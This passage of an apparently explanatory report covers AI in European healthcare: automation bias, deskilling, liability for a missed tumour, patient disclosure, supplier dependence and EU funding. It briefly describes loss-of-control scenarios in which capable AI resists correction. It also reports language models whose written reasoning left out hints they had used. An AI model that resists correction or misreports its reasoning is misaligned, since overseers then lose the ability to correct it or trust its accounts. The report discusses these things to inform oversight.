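Experience helped, but even the most experienced group did much worse when the suggestion was wrong. The problem is probably smaller in real clinics, because the researchers first built up trust with ten correct suggestions and then made almost a third of the suggestions wrong. The most experienced group had only five radiologists, and none of the answers affected a patient.

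Training may not be enough to prevent this. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues reported a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73% on average, while the others scored 85%. The trial had no untrained group, so the training may have reduced the harm, but it didn't eliminate it.

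The academies' training programmes should include practice in finding AI errors. Airport screening machines sometimes insert an image of a fake weapon into a bag's X-ray to keep staff alert and measure how many of these images they catch. Hospitals could similarly include cases with known AI errors in training sessions, away from real patients' records.

#### Doctors, AI and both together

Comparisons of doctors alone, AI alone and both together are more useful than studies that look only at errors, because they also include the effects of good advice. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 106 experiments from many fields, including medicine. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than both when people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

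Studies of diagnosis fit this pattern:

- In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues gave 50 American doctors written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.
- Selin Everett and colleagues (2025) tested a version of GPT-4 that they had adapted to work with doctors. Seventy American doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they consulted the AI after forming their own opinion, and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored about 90%.

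The second study shows that better design can help doctors use more of what the AI offers. It also provides some evidence against the common advice that doctors should always form their own opinion first, though the difference between 82% and 85% is small.

In both studies, somebody had already examined the patient and written down the relevant facts. A real patient may forget to mention a symptom, and noticing this is part of the doctor's job. The scores for AI alone show how well it solves a prepared case, which is easier than seeing patients in a clinic. GPT-4 is also an old model, but newer models widen the gap between AI alone and doctors using AI if doctors still don't follow good advice, as in the study by Wu and colleagues.

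Radiologists can also trust AI too little. Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues (2023) studied 180 radiologists who read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. The predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The researchers concluded that hospitals should usually assign a case to either a radiologist or the AI, not both. A general instruction to be more sceptical of AI would make this problem worse. Doctors need to know when the AI is likely to be right.

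### Polish colonoscopies after the introduction of AI

Oversight also depends on doctors keeping the skills to notice errors. The Council of Europe lists automation bias and loss of skills among the ways AI could affect the relationship between doctors and patients. The best-known evidence on skills comes from a 2025 study of four Polish endoscopy centres by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues.

During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the screen. In a 2024 review of 44 randomised trials, Saeed Soleymanjahi and colleagues found that doctors detected at least one adenoma in 45% of patients when they used the software and in 37% when they did not.

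The Polish centres introduced the software at the end of 2021 and then used it on some days but not on others. Budzyń and colleagues wanted to know how well the doctors did without AI once they had become used to it. They compared colonoscopies from the three months before its introduction with those from the three months after:

| Period | AI during the examination | Patients | With at least one adenoma |
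|---|---|---|---|
| Before | No | 795 | 28.4% |
| After | No | 648 | 22.4% |
| After | Yes | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by six percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience doesn't explain it.

Loss of skill is a plausible explanation, but the study can't prove it. The researchers did not randomly assign patients to the periods before and after AI was introduced, so the patients may have differed in ways the adjustment missed. The centres also did far more colonoscopies in the second period (1,382, up from 795), and hurried doctors may find less. Detection with AI was also slightly lower than detection had been before AI was introduced. That difference could be due to chance, but it would fit a cause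 that affected all examinations, such as workload. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive when the familiar marks were missing, which would be easier to reverse.

Either explanation matters to hospitals when the software fails. A centre could schedule regular sessions without AI and track each doctor's detection rate in them. Patients in those sessions may miss out on a better examination, so using recorded videos where possible would be fairer. Trainees need more unaided practice than experienced doctors, because someone who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill.

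### Whether a doctor has to review every case

Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued in 2025 that radiologists and AI should often have separate roles instead of working on the same image. The case against compulsory review is strongest for narrow, frequent tasks where AI is very accurate and doctors are scarce. Review then takes time that other patients need, and the reviewer may dismiss correct findings. In the diabetes trial by Wolf and colleagues, an advantage of the AI eye examination was that it was available on the spot. Some of that advantage might have been lost if the law had required a specialist to confirm each result first.

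Supporters of review reply that somebody has to answer for the decision. A doctor can explain it to the patient, take account of facts that aren't in the image and correct it later. Legal responsibility is a separate question. Belgium's disability council wants the doctor-patient relationship to remain "human-to-human", according to The Brussels Times.

Their other argument is that a program trained on data from few patients with an unusual disease or an implant may fail in ways a doctor would notice at once. This is a good reason to involve doctors in unusual cases, but a weaker reason to have them confirm thousands of routine results, because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), volunteers who searched images of luggage for tools missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only one in 100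 did. A doctor who confirms normal X-rays all day is in a similar position, and will probably miss some of the few X-rays that the AI got wrong.

Hospitals can keep people responsible for an AI system without having them review every case. They could limit the AI to common cases, send unusual images to a doctor automatically, have specialists check a random sample of the rest, and name a clinician with the power to switch the system off. This could satisfy the AI Act and arguably count as "strict" oversight. It is harder to reconcile with Martí-Bonmatí's view that AI should never replace professionals, because the AI would replace a doctor's reading in routine cases. For most medical AI, especially language models that advise on treatment, the evidence doesn't yet justify dropping case-by-case review.

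### What a hospital needs before it introduces a tool

According to a Philips report covered in Euronews' *Clinicians are embracing AI faster than hospitals can handle, report finds* (2026), AI saves health professionals weeks of working time a year, but health systems are struggling to keep pace with demand. Philips sells AI to hospitals, so it has an interest in both findings. The second is still plausible, because a doctor can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a hospital needs months to choose, connect and test a product. Doctors who don't want to wait may use tools that nobody at the hospital has checked.

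Claims about saved time also need testing. Paul Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 doctors at the University of California, Los Angeles, to one of two note-taking tools or to their usual way of working. One tool cut the time spent on notes by about 10% compared with usual work, while the other made no clear difference. The doctors used the tools in only about a third of visits, so the average is a poor guide to how much time a frequent user would save.

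**Connecting AI to the record system** is the first practical obstacle. Alison Noble, the Oxford engineer in the working group, told EASAC that older hospital systems and new AI platforms can't yet exchange data well enough. A busy radiologist may not open the lung program's results if they appear in a separate window with its own password. In the usual image viewer, the radiologist would see them next to the patient's history.

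**Alert limits** should depend on how many alerts staff have time to follow up. The screening program in the earlier example raised 551 alarms per 10,000 people, which would take about 92 hours to follow up at ten minutes each. A clinic with only 60 hours can follow up 360 alarms, so it has to either hire staff, raise the cut-off (and accept more missed cancers), or not introduce the program. Clinicians are also less likely to act on each alert when they receive more of them. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied 112 primary care clinicians in New York and found that their chance of accepting a reminder from the record system fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same visit.

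Local testing can start with the program running in the background, so that staff can compare its results with their own and count how many alerts they would get on a normal day. But a background test can't show automation bias, because nobody is relying on the output yet. The hospital should then run a limited trial on one ward and measure how often staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject good advice.

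Hospitals can easily forget to budget staff time for this work. Somebody has to train colleagues, review errors and speak to the manufacturer, and those hours come out of patient care unless the hospital pays for them. Noble also pointed to scepticism about AI's accuracy and accountability, and in some areas of medicine a fear that it will replace people. Noble proposed measures including solid validation studies, explanations that clinicians can understand, and training that shows how AI complements their judgement. WHO/Europe likewise asks governments to train staff in the basics of AI, ethics and data governance, and to set up centres of excellence that test technologies and share what works. Small hospitals would benefit most from these centres because they could borrow expertise they can't afford to employ.

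### Two meanings of "loss of control"

EASAC's launch notice cites warnings from leading AI researchers about "a potential loss of control" as a sign of how hard it is to anticipate and control AI's risks. A few lines later, it lists a different problem, "a loss of human control", among the dangers of using AI in healthcare without clear rules.

The researchers' warnings are about AI in general. The January 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes scenarios in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The danger would come from very capable systems that pursue goals their developers didn't intend and resist correction.

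In a hospital, losing control usually takes a more ordinary form, which Europa Press describes as a loss of human control over certain decisions. A doctor may approve a treatment plan without reading it properly, or a patient may drop down a waiting list because of a score that nobody can explain. This can happen even if the AI isn't very capable and has no goals of its own. The headline of Redacción Médica's *La IA en sanidad, más allá de Matrix* (2026) likewise contrasts the science-fiction film *The Matrix* with a professional's greater worry, that "we professionals stop questioning" AI.

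The academies' measures are mostly suited to the hospital problem. Training, usable design, independent audits and clear accountability make it more likely that somebody notices a bad decision and can reverse it. They would do little about the general problem, because a hospital can switch off its own copy of a program but can't influence how a technology company trains its next model. The AI Act addresses that separately in its rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models, who must assess and reduce systemic risks. The code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025 lists loss of control as one of these risks. The EU Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (November 2026) also covers safety and human agency.

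The two problems overlap more when hospitals use AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only giving advice. The lung program can mark a nodule but can't order a biopsy. An agent with full access to the record system could book scans, change prescriptions and message patients, perhaps hundreds of times before anyone checked. A hospital can limit the damage by giving the agent access only to the functions it needs, requiring a clinician to confirm every prescription, and letting staff cut off the agent's access without shutting down the record system.

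## Who is responsible when AI causes harm, and what patients are told

The academies' eighth recommendation would require developers to involve patients in designing AI, and hospitals to tell patients when they use it. The academies also call for "accessible recourse", presumably a way to complain and get compensation that ordinary people can manage. In EASAC's launch notice, Martí-Bonmatí adds that liability must be clear, that patients need "meaningful explanations", and that health systems must avoid depending on individual technology companies.

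Liability, the legal duty to pay for harm, compensates victims and gives those who may have to pay a reason to be careful (*Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare*). According to WHO/Europe, only 8% of countries in its region have liability standards for AI in health, and 86% cite legal uncertainty as an obstacle. Fifty states answered the survey, so 8% is four countries (Adib, Letchford and colleagues, 2026, *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*). The others still have their ordinary rules on medical mistakes and faulty products, but it is often unclear how these apply to AI.

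### A missed tumour

Suppose the lung program marks nothing on a woman's CT scan. The radiologist looks at the scan, agrees and reports it as normal. Eleven months later, a second scan shows a tumour, and a specialist who goes back to the first scan can see it there as a small nodule. With prompt treatment, she would have had a 70% chance of surviving for five years, but the delay has reduced it to 45%.

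She can sue the manufacturer, the hospital, the radiologist or all three:

| Defendant | What she has to prove | Where the claim can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | The program was defective, and the defect harmed her | Even a good program misses some tumours |
| Hospital | Its staff or organisation fell short of proper care, and this harmed her | It bought a certified program and followed the instructions |
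| Radiologist | A competent colleague would have reported the nodule, and the mistake harmed her | The nodule was hard to see |

Each claim requires proof that the mistake caused the harm, which is hard to establish with cancer. Suppose the patient dies within five years and her family sues. Of 100 patients like her, 30 would have died even with prompt treatment, and 55 die after the delay. The chance that the delay caused her death is therefore 25 in 55, or 45%. A court that asks whether the delay "more likely than not" killed her would reject the claim. French courts can compensate for a lost chance, so they might award about €91,000 for a loss worth €200,000. German courts normally require near-certainty. They reverse the burden of proof if the doctor made a gross error, but they seldom treat a misread image as one.

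### The claim against the manufacturer

The EU has had rules on defective products since 1985 and updated them in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. The new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 explicitly treats software as a product, whether the hospital installs it or uses it over the internet. The manufacturer is liable even if nobody was careless. The rules cover physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Liability of Healthcare AI Providers in the EU*. They don't cover purely financial losses, such as money an AI agent loses for a customer, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

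A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect. If the manufacturer states that the program finds 90% of nodules, people should expect it to miss one in ten. The patient's case would be much stronger if the program did far worse on nodules like hers and the instructions didn't mention it.

In *Liability in AI-Driven Healthcare* (2026), Portugal's National Council of Ethics for the Life Sciences, the Spanish Bioethics Committee and the Italian Committee for Bioethics see a problem with the directive's definition of a defect. They argue that a program that overlooks a lesion may be inaccurate rather than unsafe, and they want "lack of performance" to count as a defect. They acknowledge that this would considerably extend the directive, but it may be a smaller step than they think. The directive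 already requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent harm has failed to do so, as when a smoke alarm stays silent during a fire. A program that looks for early cancer is arguably similar, but courts will have to decide.

The directive also makes it easier to prove a defect:

1. The patient presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the two scans and a specialist's opinion.
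2. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and complaints from other hospitals. The court limits this to what is necessary and can protect trade secrets.
3. If the manufacturer doesn't comply, the court presumes that the program was defective. It does the same if the program broke safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned.
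4. If the patient proves a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes that the defect caused the injury.
5. If the case is so technical that she still faces excessive difficulty, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court presumes it.

Disclosure of the manufacturer's files could decide this case, because no patient could discover from her own scan how often the program misses nodules like hers. Suppose the files show that it missed 12 of 40 nodules that were similar in size and position. If the program found 90% of such nodules, it would miss 12 or more of the 40 by chance less than once in 2,000 times.

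The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. On causation, it could argue that 30 of the 55 patients who die after such a delay would have died anyway. It can also avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has excluded this defence.

The radiologist's mistake doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient, even if it contributed to the harm. But the manufacturer could argue that it instructed radiologists to read every scan themselves, so nobody was entitled to rely on the program alone.

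A breach of the AI Act could help the patient prove a defect, as Bird & Bird point out. But the Act's high-risk duties won't apply to the lung program before August 2028, if they ever do. Until then, the patient would have to rely mainly on breaches of the MDR.

Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, has described similar obstacles for patients, according to Medical Brief. Patients may struggle to learn how a product works, to suggest a reasonable alternative design or to prove that the AI caused the outcome. The companies and hospitals involved may blame one another, or have contracts that shift liability between them. The EU directive eases some of these obstacles by requiring disclosure, not requiring patients to propose another design, and preventing manufacturers from limiting their liability to patients by contract. Patients still have to pay for lawyers and experts until the case ends.

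#### The deadline of 9 December 2026

Member states had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's government, for example, approved a draft law in December 2025. The new rules cover only products that come onto the market after the deadline. Older programs still fall under the 1985 rules, which lack the new disclosure duty and presumptions. Lawyers have long disagreed on whether those older rules cover software. A major update can count as a new product, so the rules a patient can use may depend on the version number in her file.

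If the patient's country is late in putting the directive into national law, she can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. Courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible, and she might be able to claim damages from the state, but both routes are slower and less certain.

### The claims against the hospital and the radiologist

The directive doesn't make a hospital liable just for using a defective program, but a hospital that builds its own software or substantially modifies a purchased product can count as a manufacturer. Otherwise, national law applies, and it usually requires fault. Hospitals are generally liable for their employees' mistakes. They can also be at fault themselves, for instance if they ignored a safety warning, set the program's cut-off too high or never trained the radiologist.

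The radiologist's liability depends on what a competent colleague would have done. The radiologist can't excuse a miss by pointing out that the program also found nothing, because reading the scan was the radiologist's job. Some countries, including Italy since 2017, protect doctors who follow clinical guidelines. But *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a paper on Italian law, argues that following an algorithm is very different, because the doctor can't see the steps behind its answer.

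The three ethics committees worry that if a highly accurate program gives only a diagnosis, the safest choice for a doctor is to agree with it. A doctor who overrules it and turns out to be wrong can't pass any of the blame to the manufacturer.

An American experiment supports part of this argument. In 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to act as jurors in the case of a radiologist who had missed a lung cancer. 79% sided with the patient when AI had found the cancer, compared with 64% when AI had missed it too and 65% when no AI was involved. Overruling a correct program therefore counted against the radiologist, but agreeing with a wrong one gave little protection. European judges may see such cases differently from American jurors.

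The patient's evidence could also disappear. Under the AI Act, hospitals will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, but she discovers the mistake after 11 months. Hospitals could preserve the evidence cheaply by saving the program's output, version and cut-off in the patient's record, which they usually have to keep for years.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people who sue on the basis of fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, presume a causal link between the defendant's fault and what the AI did. Even so, Duffourc and Gerke (2023) warned in *The proposed EU Directives for AI liability leave worrying gaps* that some patients harmed by opaque medical AI might be unable to win a case against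 either the manufacturer or the healthcare provider.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025. This patient probably lost little, because the proposal's recitals said it didn't need to cover cases where AI only advised a person who then made the decision. The withdrawal matters more for AI that acts alone, such as software that signs off normal X-rays without a radiologist.

Some politicians want new rules. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) interviewed Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat in the European Parliament, about the gaps the withdrawal has left and the case for a renewed European approach. But the centrist groups in Parliament that support Commission President von der Leyen disagree over whether to bring liability rules back, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*. For now, the claims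 against the hospital and the radiologist depend on 27 national systems.

A WHO policy brief of 10 November 2026 focuses on the same difficulties. According to the summary in TRFT Library and Knowledge Service's *Artificial intelligence and liability in health systems across the WHO European region* (2026), complex AI can make it hard for patients to establish fault and causation. Uncertainty over whether the manufacturer, the professional or the organisation is responsible may leave gaps in accountability. The brief proposes measures to clarify responsibilities and improve access to redress.

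### Making the hospital pay first

The three committees suggest that patients should normally claim from the hospital, which would be liable whenever the harm depended on how its AI worked. The hospital could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer, or from the doctor only in cases of gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing.

The patient would no longer have to find out whether the program or the radiologist was more to blame. The EU's Court of Justice has already accepted a similar rule. In a 2011 case about a 13-year-old boy burned by a faulty heated mattress during surgery in Besançon, the court held that France could make public hospitals liable without fault for defective equipment, as long as patients could still sue the producer.

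The drawback is that hospitals would pay for faults they could not have detected. A small hospital might struggle to recover the money from a large supplier, especially if their contract limits the supplier's liability, and might therefore avoid useful AI. Compulsory insurance would spread the risk, and the committees recommend a robust insurance-based system for other reasons too, including more open reporting of errors.

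Another option is a no-fault fund, which developers would finance directly or through insurance. Sweden already has no-fault insurance for patients, although it isn't specific to AI. It covers many avoidable injuries without requiring patients to prove negligence. The lung patient would still have to show that the delay harmed her. Such a fund would give manufacturers less reason to improve their products, unless those with more claims paid higher contributions.

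The committees leave the choice of model open and suggest a "liability sandbox" in which regulators, developers and clinicians would test different rules before countries adopt them widely. For a missed tumour, making the hospital pay first seems closest to the "accessible recourse" that the academies want, because the patient already knows which hospital treated her.

### Whether patients find out that AI was used

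Unless someone tells her, the patient may never learn that a program analysed her scan, and she won't sue a manufacturer she has never heard of. EU law gives her surprisingly few rights to this information:

| Law | What it provides | Does it help the lung patient? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | People must be able to tell that they are talking to a chatbot, unless it is obvious | No, she never interacted with the program |
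| AI Act, Article 26 | Hospitals must tell people when an AI system on the Annex III list of sensitive uses helps to make decisions about them (from December 2027) | No, the program is high-risk through product law |
| AI Act, Article 86 | People can ask for an explanation of AI's role in certain harmful decisions, and of the decision's main elements | No, this also covers only Annex III systems |
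| GDPR | People can get a copy of their data, and meaningful information about the logic of fully automated decisions | She can get the program's output if the hospital kept it, but probably no explanation |
| National law | Varies by country | Yes in Italy, where a 2025 law gives patients the right to know that AI is involved in their care |

The AI Act therefore gives more rights to a patient triaged by AI in an emergency department than to a patient whose cancer AI misses. Global Health Hub Germany (2026) likewise concludes that the Act does not ensure that patients are "meaningfully informed" about AI in their care.

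The GDPR could be more useful. In 2023, the Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a bank relies heavily on it. A patient could argue the same about a program's output if the radiologist never disagrees with it, but this would be hard to prove.

A sign in the waiting room saying that the hospital uses AI would technically notify patients but wouldn't help them. Adding two sentences to the results letter would be more useful: "A computer program also checked your scan. A radiologist read the images and wrote this report." The ethics committees want doctors to go further and explain the benefits and risks, so that patients can choose an alternative. That makes sense for a treatment plan or a surgical robot, but doing it for every routine scan would take a lot of time.

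Telling patients about AI may reduce their trust, although the academies expect it to maintain trust. In a 2025 study by Moritz Reis and colleagues, 1,276 American adults saw fictitious advertisements for doctors. They rated doctors who mentioned using AI as slightly less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when the AI was only for administrative work. Hospitals shouldn't hide their use of AI for that reason, since patients who find out later may be even more suspicious, but they should test the wording on patients first.

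Patients can also complain without going to court. The AI Act lets anyone report a suspected breach to the national authority, and people can complain to a data protection authority about misuse of their data, but neither authority can order compensation for harm such as a missed tumour.

### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

A technical account of a model describes how it works in general. For the lung program, it might give the type of neural network, the number of training scans and the AUC. An explanation of a decision tells a particular patient what happened to her. It might read, "The program marked nothing. The radiologist saw the nodule but took it for a blood vessel. The program finds about 70% of nodules in that part of the lung."

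In February 2025, the Court of Justice took a similar view of automated decisions. Under the GDPR, a company has to describe, in a form people can understand, the procedure and principles it actually used and which personal data went into the result, and handing over a complex formula doesn't meet that requirement.

With good records and honest staff, a hospital can give the patient most of the explanation even if nobody fully understands the neural network. But it can't easily explain why the program missed this nodule. Developers have built tools to answer such questions, often with heat maps that colour the parts of an image that most influenced the result.

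The evidence for these tools is weak. An explanation is **faithful** if it reflects what the model used to reach its answer. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the numbers inside trained image models with random ones. Some heat-map methods still produced almost the same pictures, so those pictures couldn't have reflected what the model had learned. In 2022, Adriel Saporta and colleagues tested seven heat-map methods on chest X-rays. All seven were worse than radiologists at locating abnormalities, particularly small ones, which is especially worrying for a program that looks for nodules.

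Explanations have also done little to protect clinicians from bad advice. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) gave 457 American clinicians written cases of patients with acute breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians' diagnoses were right 73% of the time. A deliberately biased AI model lowered this by 11.3 percentage points. When heat maps showed that the model relied on irrelevant features, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference between the two drops could be due to chance. The clinicians saw the images only briefly and had no training with the tool, so practice might help.

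Language models can explain their answers fluently, but these explanations aren't necessarily faithful to how the model reached the answer either. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models questions with hints about the answer. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are old, but a hospital shouldn't treat a chatbot's account of its own reasoning as evidence in a complaint.

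Patients may not want explanations if they make AI less accurate. Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries in England, with 18 members each, to choose between more accurate AI and AI that provided explanations. Most jurors preferred accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney donors, but they gave explanations more weight for recruitment and criminal justice. The juries are also a good example of the public participation that the academies want. Similar juries could help choose a screening program's cut-off, because patients are well placed to judge how many false alarms are acceptable to find one more cancer.

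### Dependence on one supplier

Martí-Bonmatí's demand for independence from individual companies is partly about money. Suppose a hospital pays €80,000 a year for the lung program and a rival product costs the same. Switching would cost €150,000 for new connections, local testing and training, or €30,000 a year over a five-year contract. The supplier could therefore raise its price to almost €110,000 a year before the hospital would save money by leaving. If switching cost only €50,000, the limit would be €90,000.

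Closed data formats are one reason switching suppliers is expensive. A hospital that leaves a supplier loses years of marks and measurements if only that supplier's viewer can open them.

A supplier can also withdraw a product. In 2022, the German company SAP announced that it would not develop a successor to IS-H, the patient administration software in hundreds of hospitals in German-speaking countries, and would end regular support in 2027. IS-H isn't AI, but AI products that exchange data with it will need new connections. Hospitals had about five years to prepare for this change, but they may have only weeks if a start-up goes bankrupt.

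Language models can change without notice. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues found that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from other numbers fell from 84% to 51% between its March and June 2023 versions, although both had the same name. The maker of a certified medical device must control such changes because it is responsible for the whole product. Note-taking tools and general chatbots usually lack that protection.

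Several remedies exist, but none is enough by itself:

- **Export rights.** Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, customers of cloud services can take their data to another provider with no more than two months' notice. From 12 January 2027, providers can't charge for the switch. The hospital gets its data, but not the supplier's model, and the rules don't help with software that runs on the hospital's own computers.
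- **Open standards.** If the program stores its marks in DICOM, the standard format for medical images, another company's viewer can show them. The hospital still has to test the new program and choose a new cut-off, because a score of 8 from one product may not mean the same as an 8 from another.
- **Exit clauses.** A contract can require notice of model changes, access to the old version for a year and help with moving data. Small hospitals have little bargaining power, so they would do better to negotiate together. Some contracts also deposit the source code with a third party in case the supplier goes bankrupt. That helps less than it seems to, because the hospital would have the code but no manufacturer to maintain its certification.
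- **Public or open-weight models.** Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers. The hospital can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and nobody can raise the price or withdraw it. But it needs its own hardware and specialists, and it has to find and fix faults itself.

Switching is easiest where several products are about equally good, as in mammography, so hospitals can probably rely on export rights and open standards for those products. Open-weight models make more sense for language tasks, where versions change quickly and a hospital may want to keep using one it has tested.

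Open-source AI tools also raise the question of who compensates a harmed patient. The Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. If a company builds a medical product from such software, a patient can sue that company. If a hospital builds its own diagnostic tool from it, the hospital may count as the manufacturer and have no one to share the compensation with if the tool misses a tumour.

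## Who would have to act, and what other official bodies advise

Most of the academies' recommendations require action from a ministry, a regulator or the EU's legislators, though a hospital can negotiate its own exit clauses. In its launch notice, EASAC addresses the ten recommendations to policymakers without assigning any to a particular body. Several are about how hospitals organise their work, train staff and pay for software, areas where the EU has little power.

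### What the EU can and can't require

Under Article 168 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, member states are responsible for organising and delivering healthcare and for deciding how to spend the money. The EU can support and coordinate their policies, but it mostly can't replace national health laws with common ones. It has stronger powers over products and data, because it can set binding safety standards for medicines and medical devices, regulate the single market and protect personal data. The MDR, the AI Act and the EHDS all rest on these powers.

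The EU can therefore decide whether a company may sell the lung program in Portugal and what evidence the company needs. It can't make Portuguese hospitals buy the program, set its price or decide how many radiologists read each scan. The academies' call for EU-wide coordination covers both kinds of decision. Parliament and the Council could pass laws on technical standards and joint oversight of products, but a common approach to staffing or payment would need 27 governments to agree voluntarily.

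Governments have been reluctant to give up this control, for example over evaluation. In 2018, the Commission proposed that EU countries jointly assess the clinical benefit of new medicines and some devices, and that every country use the results. Several governments objected, and the law adopted in 2021 only requires countries to give the assessments "due consideration". The assessments also do not cover cost.

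Under that law, the Commission considers whether devices contain AI software when it selects them for joint assessment. However, it can choose only from a small group, mostly high-risk implants and certain devices that deliver medicines, so the lung program isn't eligible. Extending the law to more medical software may be the shortest legal route to at least the clinical part of the compulsory evaluation that the academies want. A poor result wouldn't take a program off the market, but insurers and hospitals would know about it before paying for the program.

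Coordination also requires a counterpart in each country. In January 2026, the European Commission was still asking governments whether they had a national strategy for AI in health and which authority led the work. These questions come at the end of its presentation to national health officials, *Apply AI Strategy* (2026).

### The Commission's planned initiative

The academies say their report is meant to inform an "upcoming EU initiative on AI in Healthcare". So far, the initiative is a group of programmes and a plan for 2027 rather than a draft law.

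The programmes come mainly from the Apply AI Strategy, which the Commission adopted in October 2025 to speed up the use of AI in 11 sectors. It has four flagship projects in healthcare:

- **Screening centres.** A network of medical centres will use AI to prevent or detect cancer and cardiovascular disease, and measure how well it works. The Commission wants centres in every member state by the end of 2029.
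- **A network of expertise.** Doctors, hospital managers, patients and developers will share what they have learned about introducing AI. A project called COMPASS-AI is laying the groundwork, with a focus on cancer and remote areas. It will write best-practice guidelines and map where European hospitals use AI.
- **A drug discovery challenge.** This is for diseases that are difficult to treat, such as Alzheimer's.
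- **Quicker market entry for medical devices.** The proposed revision of the MDR has the same aim.

The screening centres most closely match the academies' demands, because they will test tools locally and keep monitoring them. Their network held its second meeting online on 28 October 2026, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*.

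The network will need a comparison group to produce convincing evidence. The centres can't all start on the same day, so the Commission could draw lots to decide the order in which they start, as in the Houston study of stroke alerts. It could then compare the centres that have started with those still waiting. This would cost little extra, but it has to be planned before most centres start.

The new part of the initiative is still vague. In June 2026, the Commission asked hospitals, companies and others what helps and hinders the use of AI in health and pharmaceuticals. On 16 September, von der Leyen named healthcare as one of five priority sectors for AI, and new initiatives for these sectors were expected in November, according to ICT&health's *Europe moves to accelerate AI adoption in healthcare*.

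On 4 November, the European Commission published its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026). The plans for that year include a blueprint for applying AI in healthcare, transport, agri-food, manufacturing, defence and space, as the Chinese news agency Xinhua reported (Ma and Zhang, 2026, *欧盟委员会公布2027年工作计划*). These are the sectors von der Leyen had named, so the blueprint is probably what ICT&health was expecting. It may also be the initiative that the academies have in mind. If so, they still have some months to influence it, but it will cover several other industries as well as healthcare.

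#### The money behind it

Most of the funding specifically for medical AI comes in fairly small calls for projects:

| Purpose | EU funding | Applications closed |
|---|---|---|
| AI for medical imaging, building on EUCAIM's platform | €14.4 million | 3 March 2026 |
| Two large pilots of AI that flags findings in scans | €9 million | 1 October 2026 |
| Training in AI skills for healthcare | €7.8 million | 1 October 2026 |

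The first figure is from the January presentation, the second from the European Commission's *Large-Scale Pilots of AI and GenAI for Medical Imaging*, and the third from the funding digest fundsforNGOs. They total €31.2 million, or about seven cents per person in the EU. A further €24 million is for digital services under the EHDS, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches calls on digital technologies in health under Digital Europe Programme* (2026).

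The EU spends much more on developing AI. The European Commission says its GenAI4EU programme is worth over €700 million, spread over several years and many industries. It also says that 17 of the EU's 19 "AI Factories", which give companies access to supercomputers, work on healthcare among other topics. To follow the academies' first recommendation, the Commission could require projects that receive this money to set aside a share for independent evaluation.

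Another source of funding is EU4Health, the EU's health programme. Its 2026 budget is €680 million, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa inyectará 680 millones en 2026* (2026), but that also has to pay for work on critical medicines and the EHDS. Two of its projects involve AI, one on health data for biotechnology and the other on cardiovascular disease. In *EU4Health 2026*, Mugur (2026) tells Romanian applicants that the deadline for the 2026 calls is 24 February 2027.

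EU4Health ends in 2027. From 2028, the Commission has proposed merging it into a larger competitiveness fund, where health projects would compete with industrial ones for money. The screening network is supposed to reach all member states two years into the new budget, so its funding isn't secure yet.

### Who pays for AI in everyday care

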